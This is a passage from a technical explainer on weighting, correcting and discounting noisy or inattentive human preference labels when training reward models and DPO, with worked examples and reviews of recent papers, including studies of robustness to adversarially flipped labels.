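Li and Bampis fitted the model to a Netflix dataset in which a software fault had scrambled four raters' scores. The model's noise estimates for those four were extremely high, so their scores had little influence even though nobody had removed them. As Li and Bampis added raters, the model's estimates stabilized faster than plain averages on this dataset, but not on another. The test measured how quickly each method approached its own final answer, so it is evidence of stability rather than accuracy.

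The older procedure, which the International Telecommunication Union recommends, discards all the scores of raters who are often far from the average in both directions, but keeps the scores of those who are mostly too harsh or mostly too generous.

Ambiguity makes the differences between raters less important, so weighting helps little when an unusual output confuses everyone. If the three raters above score an output with an ambiguity of 10, the total variances are 11, 14 and 19, and the weights are 0.42, 0.33 and 0.24. Weighting then reduces the variance of the average only from 4.89 to 4.65.

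*A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (2020) leaves out ambiguity and treats a rater who was absent-minded for part of a session as highly inconsistent. It also points out that bias is relative, since adding one point to every rater's bias and subtracting one from every video's quality would predict the same scores. The model therefore has to fix the average bias at zero. If all raters score fluent answers too high, a model like this will count the excess as quality.

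These methods are still in use. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) describes inverse-variance weighting of raters as "soft rejection", because it keeps every score but gives inconsistent raters less influence. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Banding Artifacts on Compressed Videos* (2025) treats scores from a model like Li and Bampis's as the ground truth. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Rendered Human Avatar Videos* (2024) states the assumption that a rater's bias and inconsistency are the same for every video. For rare AI outputs, this is as doubtful as the one-coin model's assumption that each rater has a single accuracy.

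*Video Quality Assessment for Resolution Cross-Over in Live Sports* (2025) estimates consistency from comparisons instead of scores. A rater's consistency depends on how often they agree with other raters, and pairs with lopsided votes count for more. For the same number of votes, a pair that splits 48 to 52 counts a twenty-fifth as much as a unanimous one. A pair with a single rating doesn't count at all. This avoids penalising raters for disagreeing on close pairs, but a rater who caught the errors in the 20 dangerous pairs would get almost no credit.

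### Unequal noise in comparisons

A developer can't measure the error of a comparison label in points. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model that avoids this problem. Each option produces an impression of value that varies between occasions along a bell curve, and people choose whichever option seems better at the time. The probability of each choice depends on the gap between the options' average impressions, divided by the spread of the difference. Thurstone's general version allows some options to have a wider spread than others, as the two-threshold reward model does, but his best-known simplification makes the spread equal for all options. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes equal spread, with a slightly different curve.

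Economists who model choices allow for unequal noise by multiplying the reward gap by a scale factor that is larger when there is less noise. This is Xing's attention multiplier without the default, so they can't separate it from the gap using labels alone. They therefore let the scale depend on observable features of the person or the question.

Marsh and Phillips (2012), in *Difficult Choices*, did this with a survey about water quality in New Zealand's Hurunui River. Choices were less noisy among people who had seen the river, spent longer on the task or said they understood it well, although extra time helped only up to a point. Once the researchers allowed for these differences, people's preferences appeared to vary less, so some of the apparent disagreement was probably noise.

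Researchers can also ask people how certain they are of each choice and give more weight to the choices they are certain about. Suppose raters who read a dangerous pair say they are certain and get a weight of 1, while those who didn't read it admit this and get a weight of 0.2. The safe answer's weighted share then rises from 66% to 81% in the coin-flip variant and from 48% to 74% in the default variant. But if people who skimmed the fluent answer feel as certain as those who read both, the weights are equal and neither share changes.

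A large reward gap can also make people feel certain, regardless of how carefully they read. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, studied stated strength of preference in HelpSteer3, a public dataset of comparisons. They left out one annotator from each pair and, where all the other annotators agreed on the better answer, checked whether that person chose it too. The left-out annotator agreed 96.4% of the time when the others' preferences were weak, and 100% when they were moderate or strong. Stated strength therefore predicts agreement, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether strong preferences came from larger gaps or from less noise.

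### Uncertainty-normalized margins

In September 2026, Khorasani and colleagues proposed a training method that uses stated strength and a noise scale. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparison labels without a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer's reward as proportional to the log of how much more likely the model has become to produce it since training began, so the loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss.

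The new method adds a margin, which is the lead that the preferred answer should have over the other. The margin is larger when annotators reported a stronger preference. The method also estimates a noise scale for each prompt, with a larger number meaning more noise. The researchers tried two ways of combining them:

advantage-only score = reward gap / noise scale − margin

whole-residual score = (reward gap − margin) / noise scale

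The score replaces the reward gap in the loss. If the margin and the noise scale are both 2, the advantage-only score turns positive at a gap of 4, while the whole-residual score turns positive at a gap of 2, as it would at any noise scale. At a gap of 3, a label pushes the two rewards apart with a force of 0.31 in the advantage-only version and 0.19 in the whole-residual version. With a noise scale of 1, the force would be 0.27 in both. More noise can therefore make a label count for more or less, depending on where the margin enters the formula.

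Margins can, in principle, separate the noise scale from the gap. Suppose the same pair appears twice in the whole-residual version, with margins of 1 and 3. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the gap and leaves 2 divided by the noise scale. Khorasani and colleagues prove that this kind of calculation works only if the margins for a prompt cannot all be explained by a fixed bonus for each answer. Excluding comparisons of an answer with itself, only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in their HelpSteer3 training data and none of the 6,765 in HelpSteer2 met this condition. Even for those 12, the calculation requires the exact scores, which the labels don't provide.

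The practical method instead predicts the noise scale from features of the prompt. The researchers trained five pilot models, each on about four-fifths of the prompts, and used them to estimate reward gaps on the held-out prompts. A small network then learned to assign a larger noise scale where these gaps tended to fall short of the margins. The researchers do not claim that this scale measures noise in the annotations. Unclear prompts and errors in the pilot models could also affect it, and the researchers show that variation in answer length can too.

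They also limited the noise scale to between 0.5 and 2. In the running example, coin-flipping shrinks the log odds from 2.20 to 0.66, so correcting this would require a noise scale of about 3.3, above the limit.

The learned scale helped much more in some experiments than in others. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the best version of the method, which also adjusts for answer length, won 65.3% of 800 comparisons with ordinary DPO when the noise scale was learned and 56.6% when it was constant. Without the length adjustment, the whole-residual version won 55.8% with a learned scale and 54.8% with a constant one. An existing reward model chose the winners, and the main results come from a single training seed. Overall win rates are also weak evidence about performance on rare prompts.

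### What an inattentive label is worth

Near a tie, a label from someone who pays attention 40% of the time is worth only 16% as much as a careful label.

If p is the probability that an attentive rater chooses A, the coin-flip model gives an observed probability of P = a × p + (1 − a) × 0.5. If the reward gap changes slightly, P changes by only a times as much as p does. The information that a label carries about the gap is the square of this sensitivity divided by the variance of the label:

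information = a² × [p × (1 − p)]² / [P × (1 − P)].

When two outputs are equally good, p and P are both 0.5, and a label carries a²/4 of information, compared with 1/4 for an attentive label. The value of a label near a tie is therefore proportional to the square of the attention rate, a. At an attention rate of 0.4, it takes 1/0.4² = 6.25 labels to match one attentive label.

When the gap is large, inattention removes even more information. On the dangerous pairs, p is 0.9 and P is 0.66, so it takes 15.6 labels to provide as much information as one attentive label. Attentive raters would nearly always agree on these pairs, so their labels would have little noise, and coin flips add a lot of noise to them. The developer's 20 labels contain about as much information about the gap as 1.3 attentive labels.

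The same rule applies when raters differ in attentiveness. Suppose ten fully attentive raters and ten with an attention rate of 0.4 label the same dangerous pair. On average, 78% of them will choose the safe answer. Weighting each label by the rater's attention rate raises this to 83%, but the remaining coin flips still pull the average towards 50%. To remove that pull, count a choice of the safe answer as 1 and a choice of the other as 0, and calculate

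estimated p = 0.5 + sum of [a × (label − 0.5)] / sum of a².

On average, this gives the correct 90%. The numerator gives attentive raters more influence, and the denominator corrects for the coin flips. Near a tie, the ratio is also the most precise unbiased way to combine the labels.

### Three operations on the same labels

A developer who suspects inattention on the 20 dangerous pairs could multiply the loss by a weight, divide the reward gap by a noise scale, or correct the observed choice rate. Only the last directly removes the coin-flip answers from the data.

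If the reward model fits only these pairs, multiplying the loss by a weight makes no difference to the result. The predicted share is still 66%, whether the weight is 1 or 0.16. The weight matters when other labels pull the scores elsewhere, because a lower weight moves the result closer to the extrapolated value. (Whether a label's leverage should also affect its weight is a separate question.)

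Dividing the gap by a noise scale changes the gap that the reward model infers from the same choices. With a noise scale of 3.3, log odds of 0.66 imply the correct gap of 2.2. But coin flips don't shrink every gap by the same factor. If the true gap were 1, raters with an attention rate of 0.4 would choose the better answer 59% of the time, and a noise scale of 3.3 would give a gap of about 1.24.

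Correcting the choice rate means solving the coin-flip formula for p:

p = [P − (1 − a) × 0.5] / a = (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.4 = 0.90.

This recovers the attentive raters' choices exactly if P and a are exact. With 20 labels, however, the observed share has a standard error of √(0.66 × 0.34 / 20) = 0.11, and dividing by 0.4 raises it to 0.26.

An error of that size makes the corrected share almost useless on its own. If the safe answer wins 14 of the 20 choices, the corrected share is 100%, which corresponds to an infinite reward gap. If it wins 15, the corrected share is 112.5%. The safe answer wins 14 or more choices about 45% of the time.

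With so few labels, the correction doesn't reduce the typical error. The uncorrected share is too low by 0.24 on average, and its root-mean-square error, which combines bias and random variation, is 0.26, about the same as the corrected share's. With 200 labels, the root-mean-square error would still be 0.24 for the uncorrected share but would fall to 0.08 for the corrected one.

A developer can avoid impossible shares by putting the attention rate into the reward model's formula, as Christiano and colleagues did. The other training labels then help keep the estimated gap plausible. But 20 noisy labels contain so little information that the result also depends partly on the extrapolated value.

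### Repeated questions in survey experiments

Political scientists use the same correction for surveys. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two profiles, such as election candidates, whose characteristics researchers assign at random. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published studies and repeated each person's first question at the end. On average, 77% of people gave the same answer both times.

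The researchers assume that each person has a fixed preference but reports the opposite with probability s. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

P(same answer twice) = 1 − 2 × s × (1 − s).

Solving this for s gives the correction

corrected share = (observed share − s) / (1 − 2s).

Here s is 1 − q, with q as defined in Crowd-BT, so the attention rate is 1 − 2s and the formula is the same as the correction for coin-flippers. An agreement rate of 77% corresponds to an s of 0.13, or an attention rate of about 0.73.

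The corrected share depends on whether attentive raters would also change their answers. Suppose 90% of raters always choose the safe answer when they read a dangerous pair, and 10% always choose the other one. With an attention rate of 0.4, the observed share is 66%, repeated answers match 58% of the time, and the correction gives the right share of 90%. Now suppose instead that every attentive rater has a 10% chance of misjudging the pair each time. The observed share is still 66%, but repeated answers match only 55% of the time, and the corrected share is 100%.

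The Bradley-Terry model uses that second kind of variation to estimate the size of the gap, so removing it would exaggerate the gap. In their appendix, Clayton and colleagues advise against the correction if choices vary only because people's valuations do. They doubt this is true of typical conjoint surveys, where people's choices often violate standard models of rational choice.

Estimating the attention rate also adds uncertainty. The standard error of 0.26 assumes that the developer knows the rate. If they instead estimated it from 20 repeated pairs, the standard error would be about 0.38 by the appendix's formulas, assuming the two estimates are independent.

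A developer with few rare outputs might prefer to estimate the error rate from common ones, and some survey evidence supports this. Clayton and colleagues tested 48 combinations of news headlines and sources on two samples of people. A combination's reliability in one sample did not clearly predict its reliability in the other (correlation 0.23, p = 0.11). Differences between types of people were much more stable (correlation 0.85).

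However, every question in such a survey has the same layout and takes about the same time to read, whereas chatbot answers vary far more in length and difficulty.

If attention varies, correcting for it can reverse a comparison between two kinds of output. Suppose raters choose the better answer 70% of the time on a common pair, where their attention rate is 0.9, and 66% of the time on a dangerous pair, where it is 0.4. The corrected shares are 72% and 90%, so the dangerous pair has the larger gap between its answers. When the survey researchers made a similar correction to differences between groups of respondents, about 5% of the differences changed sign.

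### When inattentive raters share a default

The correction for random answers assumes that inattentive raters split evenly between the two answers. If they choose the fluent answer 80% of the time, both the correction and the noise scale move the result further from the truth. For each operation, the table shows the implied share of attentive raters who would choose the safe answer, based on average choice rates and a fit to these pairs alone. The correct figure is 90% in both columns.

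| Operation | Coin-flip raters | Raters who favour fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight on every label | 66% | 48% |
| Noise scale of 3.3 | 90% | 43% |
| Correction for coin flips | 90% | 45% |

When the observed share is below 50%, correcting for coin flips can only lower it. With 2,000 such pairs, the developer would get a corrected share of about 45% with a standard error of 0.03, and could be very confident in the wrong answer.

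Repeating the questions wouldn't solve this. Suppose again that 90% of people consistently choose the safe answer when they pay attention. Those who favour fluency when they aren't paying attention would match their earlier answers 53% of the time overall. From this, Clayton and colleagues' formula would give an attention rate of 0.24 and a corrected share of 42%. The researchers acknowledge that an error affecting only one option may need a different correction.

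Some defaults, such as always picking the answer on the left, are easier to deal with. In five of the eight survey replications, Clayton and colleagues found statistically significant effects of whether a profile appeared on the left or right. If a developer randomises the order of the answers, a rater who always picks the left-hand one will choose the safe answer half the time, so the correction for coin flips still works on average. A developer can't randomise fluency this way, because it is part of the answer.

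To correct for fluency, the developer has to know how often inattentive raters choose the safe answer. If that probability is d, then

p = [P − (1 − a) × d] / a.

With the true value of 0.2, this gives (0.48 − 0.12)/0.4 = 0.90, or 90%. A guess of 0.3 gives 75%, and a guess of 0.1 gives 105%, which is impossible. The developer can rule out guesses that give shares above 100%, but can't use the 20 labels to choose among the rest, so evidence about d has to come from other ratings.

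## Should ratings of unusual outputs count for less or for more?

Weights based on a rater's record don't depend on the output being rated. A developer can also weight a label by how unusual the output is, which doesn't require estimating anyone's attention. Labels of unusual outputs could get less weight because one careless label can do more damage where labels are scarce, or more weight because outputs that are rare in the rated data may be common or dangerous in use.

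### How far one label can move the model

Suppose the reward model has a separate parameter for one kind of pair, so that only labels on that kind affect its fitted gap. If n raters have labelled it and a share p of them chose the safe answer, changing one label moves the fitted gap by about

1 / [n × p × (1 − p)].

When raters choose the safe answer 66% of the time, a careless click that changes one label moves the gap by 0.0045 if there are 1,000 labels and by 0.22, about 50 times as much, if there are only 20.

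In a real reward model, a label on a rare output doesn't always have high leverage, because labels on similar outputs also constrain its score. Labels on the 20 dangerous pairs have high leverage only if the model's features distinguish the dangerous dose from a safe one. If they don't, the pairs look like any other choice between a fluent answer and a plain one, and a method that discounts unusual pairs won't discount them.

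A careful label on a rare pair has as much leverage as a careless one, so high leverage doesn't mean a label is harmful. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a way to tell helpful labels from harmful ones when a developer has some labels from an expert. The method estimates how much each label from another labeller raises or lowers the reward model's error on the expert's set. For the 20 pairs, that set would have to include hidden errors of the same kind.

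### A weight that depends on uncertainty

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, propose a way to down-weight labels that arrive one at a time. In each round, an algorithm receives a context, such as a prompt, picks two options and gets a label for which one a person prefers. An adversary who has seen the pair and the person's true preference can flip up to C labels in total. The reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the simplest kind of reward model.

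Let φ be the difference between the two options' feature lists. The algorithm keeps a covariance matrix, which records how well earlier labels have covered each direction in the space of features:

Σ = λI + κ × (sum of w × φφᵀ over earlier labels).

Here λ is the strength of regularization, which pulls the estimates towards zero, and I is the identity matrix. κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into probabilities. The uncertainty of a new pair and the weight of its label are

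uncertainty = √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ)

w = min{1, α / uncertainty},

where α is the level of uncertainty above which the discount begins.

With a single feature, and with λ, κ and the feature difference all set to 1, the uncertainty is 1/√(1 + total weight so far). The first label in an unseen direction has an uncertainty of 1, so with α = 0.2 it gets a weight of 0.2/1 = 0.20. The second label then has an uncertainty of 1/√1.2 = 0.91 and gets a weight of 0.2/0.91 = 0.22.

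| Label in the new direction | Uncertainty | Weight | Total weight so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2nd | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 5th | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.19 |
| 10th | 0.54 | 0.37 | 2.87 |
| 20th | 0.35 | 0.57 | 7.68 |
| 42nd | 0.20 | 1.00 | 25.2 |

Under this rule, twenty labels carry the weight of fewer than eight. The weight doesn't depend on which answer the rater chose, so a surprising vote for the safe answer counts as much as a vote for the fluent one. Crowd-BT, by contrast, discounts a label most when it contradicts the current scores.

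The rule caps the effect of each flipped label by keeping the weight times the uncertainty at or below α, so C flipped labels can add at most α × C to the error that the algorithm has to allow for. With d features, Di and colleagues set α to √d / (C√κ). This limit is then √(d/κ), about the size of the ordinary sampling error, however large C is. In the one-feature example, an α of 0.2 corresponds to expecting five flipped labels.

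### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns regret, which is the total reward lost over all rounds by not choosing the best option. Apart from logarithmic factors, Di and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than

(d / κ) × (√number of rounds + C).

The loss from flipped labels is therefore added to the loss from ordinary learning, and each flip adds about the same amount however long the process runs. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better across all problems of this kind.

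An unweighted method can do far worse. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) describes cases where the damage from bad feedback is multiplied by the square root of the number of rounds. In 10,000 rounds with 50 flips, the bracket above comes to 100 + 50 = 150, but without weighting, the flips alone could contribute 50 × 100 = 5,000.

The algorithm needs a value for C in advance. If the true number of flips is higher than that value, the regret bound becomes proportional to the number of rounds, which is no better than for an algorithm that never learns. Choosing a high value to be safe also makes the bound larger, because it then grows with the assumed number of flips instead of the true one.

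This is a serious problem when the bad labels come from inattention, because careless raters keep making mistakes at some rate, whereas an adversary with a fixed budget eventually runs out of flips. In the coin-flip variant of the running example, about six of the 20 labels differ from what an attentive rater would have said. With 2,000 such pairs, about 600 labels would differ. If C grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so does the bound, which then doesn't rule out an algorithm that keeps choosing the dangerous answer forever.

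Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, consider it too pessimistic to treat an ordinary person as an adversary, so they assume that people's errors shrink with experience. In their model, the error is added to the reward gap, like the default in Xing's formula, and its maximum size falls over time. If that maximum falls to a tenth of its original size by round 10,000, their lower bound on regret still grows as the number of rounds to the power 0.75, the same rate as bounds for adversaries with an equal total budget. Those earlier bounds apply to different settings, so Cheng and colleagues only suggest that learning from people whose errors shrink is no easier than learning from an adversary. The assumption that errors shrink is also doubtful for paid raters, who may tire during a session.

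### Asking more about what it trusts less

Di and colleagues' algorithm also selects which pairs raters compare. It picks the pair with the highest sum of the two options' estimated rewards and a bonus proportional to the pair's uncertainty. It therefore tends to pick the pairs whose labels it will discount, which looks contradictory.

The two rules serve different purposes. An uncertain pair is worth asking about because the algorithm has little information about it, but for the same reason a single answer could badly distort its estimate. Asking repeatedly solves both problems, so the discount only delays a conclusion about the unusual pair. In the table, the first label counts for little, but each label reduces the uncertainty and raises the weight of the next, until the 42nd counts in full.

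A developer with a finished dataset can apply the discount but can't ask repeated questions to make up for the lost influence. If the dataset has only the 20 dangerous pairs, their labels stay at a total weight of 7.7. The weights also depend on an arbitrary order, with the 20th label getting almost three times the weight of the first only because it came later.

Research since 2024 has applied the same weight to other problems. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses it in a system that aims to improve its worst outcomes instead of its average. In simulations with 20 flipped labels in 6,000 rounds, the weighted method had a total regret of about 2,600 to 2,700, compared with 5,400 to 5,500 for an unweighted method that also allowed for flips. However, Ni and Lai note that a third method, which assumed every label was honest, can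 have lower regret over a limited number of rounds. That method's stated uncertainty was too small, and in every trial with 80 flips, its range of plausible rewards did not contain the true one.

### Reasons to give rare outputs more weight

The rated data may not resemble what people ask a deployed system. If dangerous medical pairs make up 2% of the labels but 10% of use, an ordinary fit cares too little about them. The usual remedy is importance weighting:

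w = frequency in use / frequency in the rated data.

Each medical label gets a weight of 0.10/0.02 = 5, and each other label gets 0.90/0.98 = 0.92. The weighted average loss then estimates the average loss in use.

Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of equally weighted labels is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

| Share of use | Weight of each rare label | Weight of each other label | Effective number of labels |
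|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.92 | 754 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.51 | 78 |

In the last row, half of the training objective depends on 20 labels. Importance weighting also relies on those labels being sound. If 12 of the 20 raters didn't read the answers, it increases the weight of their choices along with everyone else's.

Importance weighting matters most when a reward model can't fit every kind of output at once. For example, a very crude model might have fluency as its only feature. Suppose careful raters choose the fluent answer in 70% of ordinary pairs and 10% of dangerous ones. In the original mix, the fluent answer wins 69% of all labels, so the model rewards fluency and ranks the dangerous pairs wrongly. If dangerous pairs get half the total weight, the fluent answer wins 40% of the weighted labels, so the model penalises fluency and ranks the ordinary pairs wrongly.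 A model with a feature for dangerous doses could fit both kinds, and the weights would matter much less.

High stakes are another reason for extra weight. A developer who considers an error on a dangerous pair ten times as bad as an ordinary one could multiply its loss by ten. But Ni and Lai show that focusing on the worst outcomes can also amplify the harm from bad ratings. If a system is judged on its worst 2% of outcomes, an error concentrated there can count for up to 50 times as much as it would in the overall average. In their regret bound, this focus multiplies the main term for ordinary learning by about 7 (the square root of 50) and the term for flipped labels by 50.

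### When training makes rare outputs common

Reinforcement learning changes what a language model produces, so answers that were rare when people rated them may become typical. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address this by pausing the training, reweighting the old labels to match the language model's new habits and fitting the reward model again. The weight of a pair is

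w = (new probability of A × new probability of B) / (old probability of A × old probability of B).

The weight depends on how much more or less often the language model would now produce the two answers as a pair. If both answers have become three times as likely, the weight is 3 × 3 = 9. If the fluent but dangerous answer has become ten times as likely and the safe one a tenth as likely, the weight is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the old comparison label gains no influence even though the dangerous answer is now far more common.

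These weights vary enormously when the outputs are text. If each of an answer's 50 words becomes 20% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 9,100 times as likely. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a tenfold larger maximum can require 100 times as many labels for the same guarantee. To limit this, they flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001 and applying a second smoothing step. Raising a weight of one million to that power gives 1.014, so the weights in their language experiments were close to equal.

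In a summarization task, the full procedure still raised a small language model's win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model standing in for people. But much of the gain may come from a change other than the reweighting. The procedure also resets the penalty for drifting, so that the language model has to stay close to its most recent version instead of the original. In a separate comparison with one run of each method, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time and resetting the penalty alone won 67.5%. Adding one round of reweighting gave 68.6%, and two rounds gave 71.7%.

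Reweighting old ratings cannot help if the rated data contain nothing like the new outputs. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the language model's latest answers during training.

A developer can combine a discount with extra weight, because importance weights reflect how much an error matters, while uncertainty weights limit how far one label can mislead. If the 20 labels have an importance weight of 5 and an average uncertainty weight of 0.38, as in the earlier table, each counts as 1.9 on average, about twice as much as an ordinary label.

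### What replaces a discounted rating

When a developer discounts a rating, the score depends more on other ratings or on regularization. If the rare pairs have their own parameter and there is no regularization, only their ratings determine their score, so discounting those ratings equally has no effect.

In a reward model with shared features, the result is roughly an average:

fitted gap = relative weight × rated gap + (1 − relative weight) × extrapolated value.

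The relative weight is the ratings' share, between 0 and 1, of the total influence on this gap. Discounting the ratings lowers this share, so the developer is in effect choosing to trust the common outputs more.

Suppose that fluent answers usually win ordinary comparisons, so that extrapolation favours the fluent answer by 1.0. The rated gap is 0.66 in favour of the safe answer. The two answers tie when

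relative weight × 0.66 = (1 − relative weight) × 1.0,

which gives a relative weight of 1/1.66 = 0.60. Below that, the reward model prefers the dangerous answer, even though most raters chose the safe one.

A moderate discount can be enough to make the reward model favour the dangerous answer. If the 20 labels have a relative weight of 0.75 at full strength, they have three times the influence of everything else. Halving their weights reduces that ratio to 1.5 and the relative weight to 0.60, so the answers tie. If the labels' average weight were 0.38, their relative weight would fall to 0.54, and the reward model would favour the dangerous answer by 0.11.

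The threshold depends on what the developer first does about inattention. With a correction that restored the true gap of 2.20, any relative weight above 1/3.2 = 0.31 would put the safe answer first, though such a correction is very noisy with 20 labels. If inattentive raters favour fluency, the rated gap is −0.08, and no relative weight would put the safe answer first as long as extrapolation also favours the fluent answer. If extrapolation instead favoured the safe answer by 1.0, discounting the ratings to any relative weight below 0.93 would put the safe answer first.

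### When a discount reduces the error

The choice depends on whether the ratings or the extrapolation are further from the truth. Let e be the error of the extrapolated value, b the average error of the rated gap, and v the variance of the rated gap. If the extrapolated value is fixed, the expected squared error of the fitted gap is

[relative weight × b + (1 − relative weight) × e]² + relative weight² × v.

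Careful ratings have a b of about zero, and the error is then smallest when

relative weight = e² / (e² + v).

This is inverse-variance weighting again, with the squared error of extrapolation in place of a second rater's variance. Twenty attentive raters would give a v of 1/(20 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.56. In the running example, extrapolation gives −1.0 when the true gap is 2.20, so e is −3.2 and the best relative weight is 0.95. If extrapolation were off by only 0.5, the best relative weight would be 0.31, so having few labels justifies a large discount only where extrapolation is accurate.

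Coin-flipping changes the answer because it makes the ratings understate the gap. The ratings average 0.66, so b is −1.54, and v is 0.22. The table shows the expected squared error when extrapolation gives −1.0.

| Relative weight of the ratings | Average fitted gap | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| 0 | −1.0 | 10.2 |

Even with 60% of the raters not reading, the ratings are much better than the extrapolation, and discounting them at all makes the result worse. A small discount would help only if the extrapolated value were above about 0.52, where the slope of the error formula at full weight is zero. Discounting towards zero, meaning no preference, makes the result worse because random inattention has already shrunk the gap and the discount shrinks it further.

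Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, similarly divide the error into the bias that a discount introduces and the damage from bad labels that remain. They tested two defences on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit answers, using a simplified language model with fixed features. One defence removed the 30% of pairs whose labels would change the model most if flipped, and the other gave those pairs less weight. They then measured how far each resulting model was from one trained on clean labels, where zero means no difference.

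| Labels | No defence | Remove high-impact pairs | Discount them | Correct for random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 30% flipped at random | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| 30% flipped, all high-impact | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 | 0.304 |

The middle row is the most relevant to inattention, because flipping 30% of labels at random is equivalent to having raters who pay attention 40% of the time and otherwise choose by coin flip. Removing or discounting the high-impact pairs barely helped, while the correction, which used the true flip rate, removed about three-quarters of the damage. When the bad labels were concentrated on the discounted pairs, discounting worked much better, but the correction nearly doubled the damage. With random flips and extra regularization, removing high-impact pairs was slightly worse than removing the same number of pairs at random.

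Yang and colleagues base their impact score only on how different the two answers' features are. The score ignores whether a pair has neighbours, so their work doesn't directly test discounting rare outputs. But it supports the formula's conclusion that a discount is appropriate when errors are worse on the discounted pairs than elsewhere, and that random errors need a correction.

To use the formula, a developer needs an estimate of e. The developer can't calculate e for a single rare output without knowing the true gap, but can estimate its typical size from many kinds of rare output that have ratings. The developer leaves out each kind in turn, extrapolates its gap from the rest and compares the result with the rated gap. If the ratings are careful, the average squared difference is about e² + v. For example, if that average is 1.5 and v is 0.5, then e² is about 1.0 and the best relative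 weight is about 0.67.

This comparison is unreliable if raters favour fluency on common outputs as well as rare ones, because the extrapolated value and the rated gap then contain the same bonus for fluency. The bonus cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other, so extrapolation will look accurate and the formula will give a larger discount. On the 20 pairs, the few raters who noticed the dose would then lose influence to thousands of labels from people who were also judging by style.

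## What happens to reward models trained on weighted ratings?

The error formula for a discount applies to one reward gap at a time and assumes that the developer knows how wrong the extrapolation is. In real training, the weights affect thousands of pairs at once, nobody knows the true gaps, and a language model then learns from the reward model's scores. Since 2024, several groups have tested weighting and cleaning ratings under these conditions.

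### Cleaning without knowing the raters

Early methods looked for bad labels without using the raters' identities. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* that the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers indicates how good the label is. They used this difference to adjust training automatically, and reported more stable reward models and better language models. On rare outputs, this approach has the same weakness as Crowd-BT, because a correct vote for the safe answer can look like a bad label.

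*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) instead used eight highly rated outside reward models to check the labels in Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human comparisons. For about 26% of labels, at most three of the eight models agreed with the label. Three people then re-examined a sample. When they and all eight models disagreed with the original label, the original rater had made a plain mistake in 64% of cases.

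Yeh and colleagues based a data-cleaning method on the sources of error they had identified. In 77% of comparisons, GPT-4 judged a language model trained on the cleaned data to be as good as or better than one trained on the original data. Disagreement was more common among labels about harmlessness (39%) than among labels about helpfulness (21%), often because both answers were bad. A developer who dropped every label with low agreement would therefore lose a larger share of the harmlessness labels than of the helpfulness labels.

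In later work, some researchers estimate how reliable each rater is, and others learn the weights from a small set of trusted labels.

### Weighting by reliability and agreement

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Like DPO, the method uses no separate reward model, so the results show how weighting affects a language model rather than a reward model.

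The method first runs Dawid-Skene with three possible answers (A, B or a tie). This gives each rater a reliability score and each pair a most probable label, and the researchers drop the pairs whose most probable label is a tie. They then weight each remaining pair by how far the reliable raters agree:

agreement = 1 − entropy of the reliability-weighted votes

w = 0.5 × [1 + tanh(agreement / λ)]

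Entropy, in bits, is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. λ controls how steeply the weight rises. With λ at 1 and five equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 split gets 0.64 and a 3–2 split gets 0.51, so a 3–2 pair counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

The training data came from real disagreements, with 10,461 comparisons by 227 people in MultiPref and 11,824 in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated all annotations in the same list position as one person's. They tried three training methods on two language models and measured how often the resulting answers beat a reference model's. The reliability method raised 32 of the 36 scores, and 15 of these increases were statistically significant. The largest gains came with SimPO, a relative of DPO that performed poorly on HelpSteer2. Training with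 SimPO on that dataset cut one model's win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and the reliability method brought it back up to 25.6%.

Huang and colleagues also tested the parts separately by training an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO on MultiPref. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The middle column shows results adjusted for answer length.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
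|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability-based labels only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |
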